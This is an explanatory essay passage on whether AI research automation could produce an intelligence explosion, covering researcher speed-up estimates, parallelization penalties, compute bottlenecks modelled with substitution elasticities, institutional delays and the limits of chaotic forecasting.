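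In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge points out that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can simulate possibilities in their heads instead of trying them out in the world. Simulation works well for bridges, because engineers know the relevant physics, but it is less reliable for cells as long as biologists don't know all the rules that cells follow.

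### What AI researchers expect

AI research suits fast thinkers because most of its experiments run on computers. But the experiments still take time, because training a model is a long computation and thinking faster doesn't automatically give researchers more chips.

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power for experiments grew at the usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives their answers:

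| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for future progress | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
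| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Even the highest estimate is far below 900. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, but they disagreed about how much more the AI staff could learn from the same chips. One thought that eliminating every bug would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others thought it could make them up to five times faster. Estimates of the speedup from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments can mislead because some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

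Forethought found the five respondents through its professional contacts, and they answered before reasoning models appeared. The scenario also combines faster thinking with more copies, so the answers don't show what speed alone would do. For comparison, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers about the effect of researcher quality. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one.

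In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with as much computing power as a normal one but a fifth of the staff, who think 50 times more slowly and have a lower ceiling on ability. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress than a normal one should also expect a company with fast AI staff to make much more.

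They acknowledge that the two cases may not mirror each other, and the difference could be large. The 100-day project would take 3,040 days with staff 50 times slower, or 30 times as long, but 41 days with staff 50 times faster, a gain of only 2.4 times. Expecting slow staff to achieve very little is therefore weak evidence that fast staff would achieve a great deal, unless the fast staff can use extra thinking to get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

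### Duplicated effort

Models of research usually count faster thinking as extra labor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI algorithms, *F* is research effort, which combines labor and computing power, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, sets the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a research effort 30 times as large makes progress only about 5.5 times as fast, because people duplicate one another's work.

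A team that thinks and experiments 30 times faster avoids this penalty because it fits 30 days of work into one. If the team also had 30 copies of each member and ran proportionally more experiments, it would progress 30 × 5.5, or about 164 times as fast. Counting the same team as 900 times as much ordinary labor and computing power would give only √900, or 30 times, so treating fast researchers as extra researchers can greatly understate the value of serial speed. In practice, experiments would speed up less than thinking, so the true figure would be lower than 164.

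Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from production. Doubling a factory's inputs can double its output, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Trammell thinks the usual formula for research progress is still too optimistic, because it allows progress at any speed if there are enough researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

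A field can use only a limited amount of research effort at any given time, but better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise that limit. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI does the research. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress accelerates more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

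AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to train a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. The same experiment could measure the value of serial speed by comparing ten ordinary agents with one agent that runs ten times as fast, if both get the same computing power for experiments.

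### The dispute over computing power

How much fast thinkers could achieve in AI research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is the amount of thinking, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α is 0.5 in the table below. If ρ is negative, the pace of progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking a company adds.

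| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | None |

Epoch AI argued for a value of −0.4, which implies a tight bottleneck and is taken from an estimate for labor and machinery in American manufacturing. Forethought replied that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not faster or smarter ones. It considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely. With a thousand times as much thinking, progress would be about five times faster under Epoch's value and 10 to 32 times faster under Forethought's range. Their predictions differ much more for even larger increases.

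Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Forethought points out that the number of these the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But AI companies hired many more researchers in that decade, which could have offset the effect of fewer large experiments.

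Whitfill and Wu studied spending by four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how far the companies shifted toward it. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if labor and computing power can easily replace each other, and 0 if adding one is useless without adding the other. They estimated it at 2.58 using raw computing power. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

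The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but could distort both results if it changed.

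Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises when a model gains one point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which avoids having to choose a value for ρ. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which models gained about 16 points. That works out at 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They also think the benefit per point has been rising, so it may eventually reach 15%.

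*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor could take over research tasks from people, but leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration. Its results therefore aren't evidence against such a bottleneck.

For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the amount of thinking raised to the power 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. With the same equipment, a thousand times as much thinking would multiply research effort by about 126. This estimate assumes that today's spending shares still reflect the value of thinking when it is a thousand times more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* stresses that research may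 also need technical equipment and laboratories.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that fixed lags of a few years would delay rapid progress but not prevent it. That holds if researchers can start the next project before the last one's results arrive. If each project needs the previous one's results, the lag recurs every time, as the six months of chip manufacturing does.

### When the other party sets the pace

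If two companies negotiate a contract over ten rounds and each takes two days to answer every time, the talks last 40 days. If one side starts answering instantly, they still last 20 days. If both sides use fast agents, they could exchange every offer within minutes, but the people in charge would still have to approve the result.

Trust also takes time, because it depends partly on a record of behavior. A customer who wants to be 95% sure that a purchasing agent makes serious mistakes on fewer than one order in a thousand needs to see about 3,000 orders in a row without one. At ten orders a day, that takes 300 days, and thinking faster doesn't make the orders arrive sooner. Running many copies of the agent in parallel does help. With a hundred similar customers, the agent could build the same record in three days if the customers shared their results. But a customer can't learn within days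 whether an agent will keep a ten-year promise, however fast it thinks or however many copies are running.

Institutions sometimes impose delays on purpose. A 60-day public comment period gives residents time to hear about a plan, organize and object. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Faster planning might have produced better proposals, but the developers would still have needed local consent. AI companies would face similar limits. Forethought lists stakeholder meetings among the tasks that might not be automated even if a company had abundant AI labor.

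A fast negotiator can prepare answers to likely objections or talk to other suppliers while it waits for a reply. How much this helps depends on how well it understands the other side, and models in negotiation experiments have often failed to use such understanding to get better deals.

### The limits of prediction

A fast thinker might hope to avoid some waiting by predicting what will happen. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can see. If an error starts at size *e*, doubles every *d* days and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size *E*, the forecast is useful for

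*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Suppose errors double every two days. Halving the initial error then adds two days, whether the forecast previously reached three days ahead or thirty.

Extra computation extends the forecast even less. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the boxes' size in all three dimensions takes eight times as many boxes and twice as many time steps, or 16 times the computation. A thousand times as much computation therefore shrinks the boxes only about 5.6-fold in each dimension. If the error shrinks in the same proportion, this extends the forecast by about five days, and a million times as much computation extends it by ten. If the error comes from poor measurements instead, extra computation adds almost nothing.

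Markets and politics may also have limits of this kind, but nobody knows how quickly errors grow in them, so there is no comparable calculation.

Extra computation is more useful for dealing with uncertainty than for removing it. A fast system can run thousands of forecasts from slightly different starting points to estimate how likely each outcome is, and it can change its plans as soon as new measurements arrive. A shipping company that can't know a storm's path three weeks ahead can still reroute its ships within minutes of the first reliable forecast.
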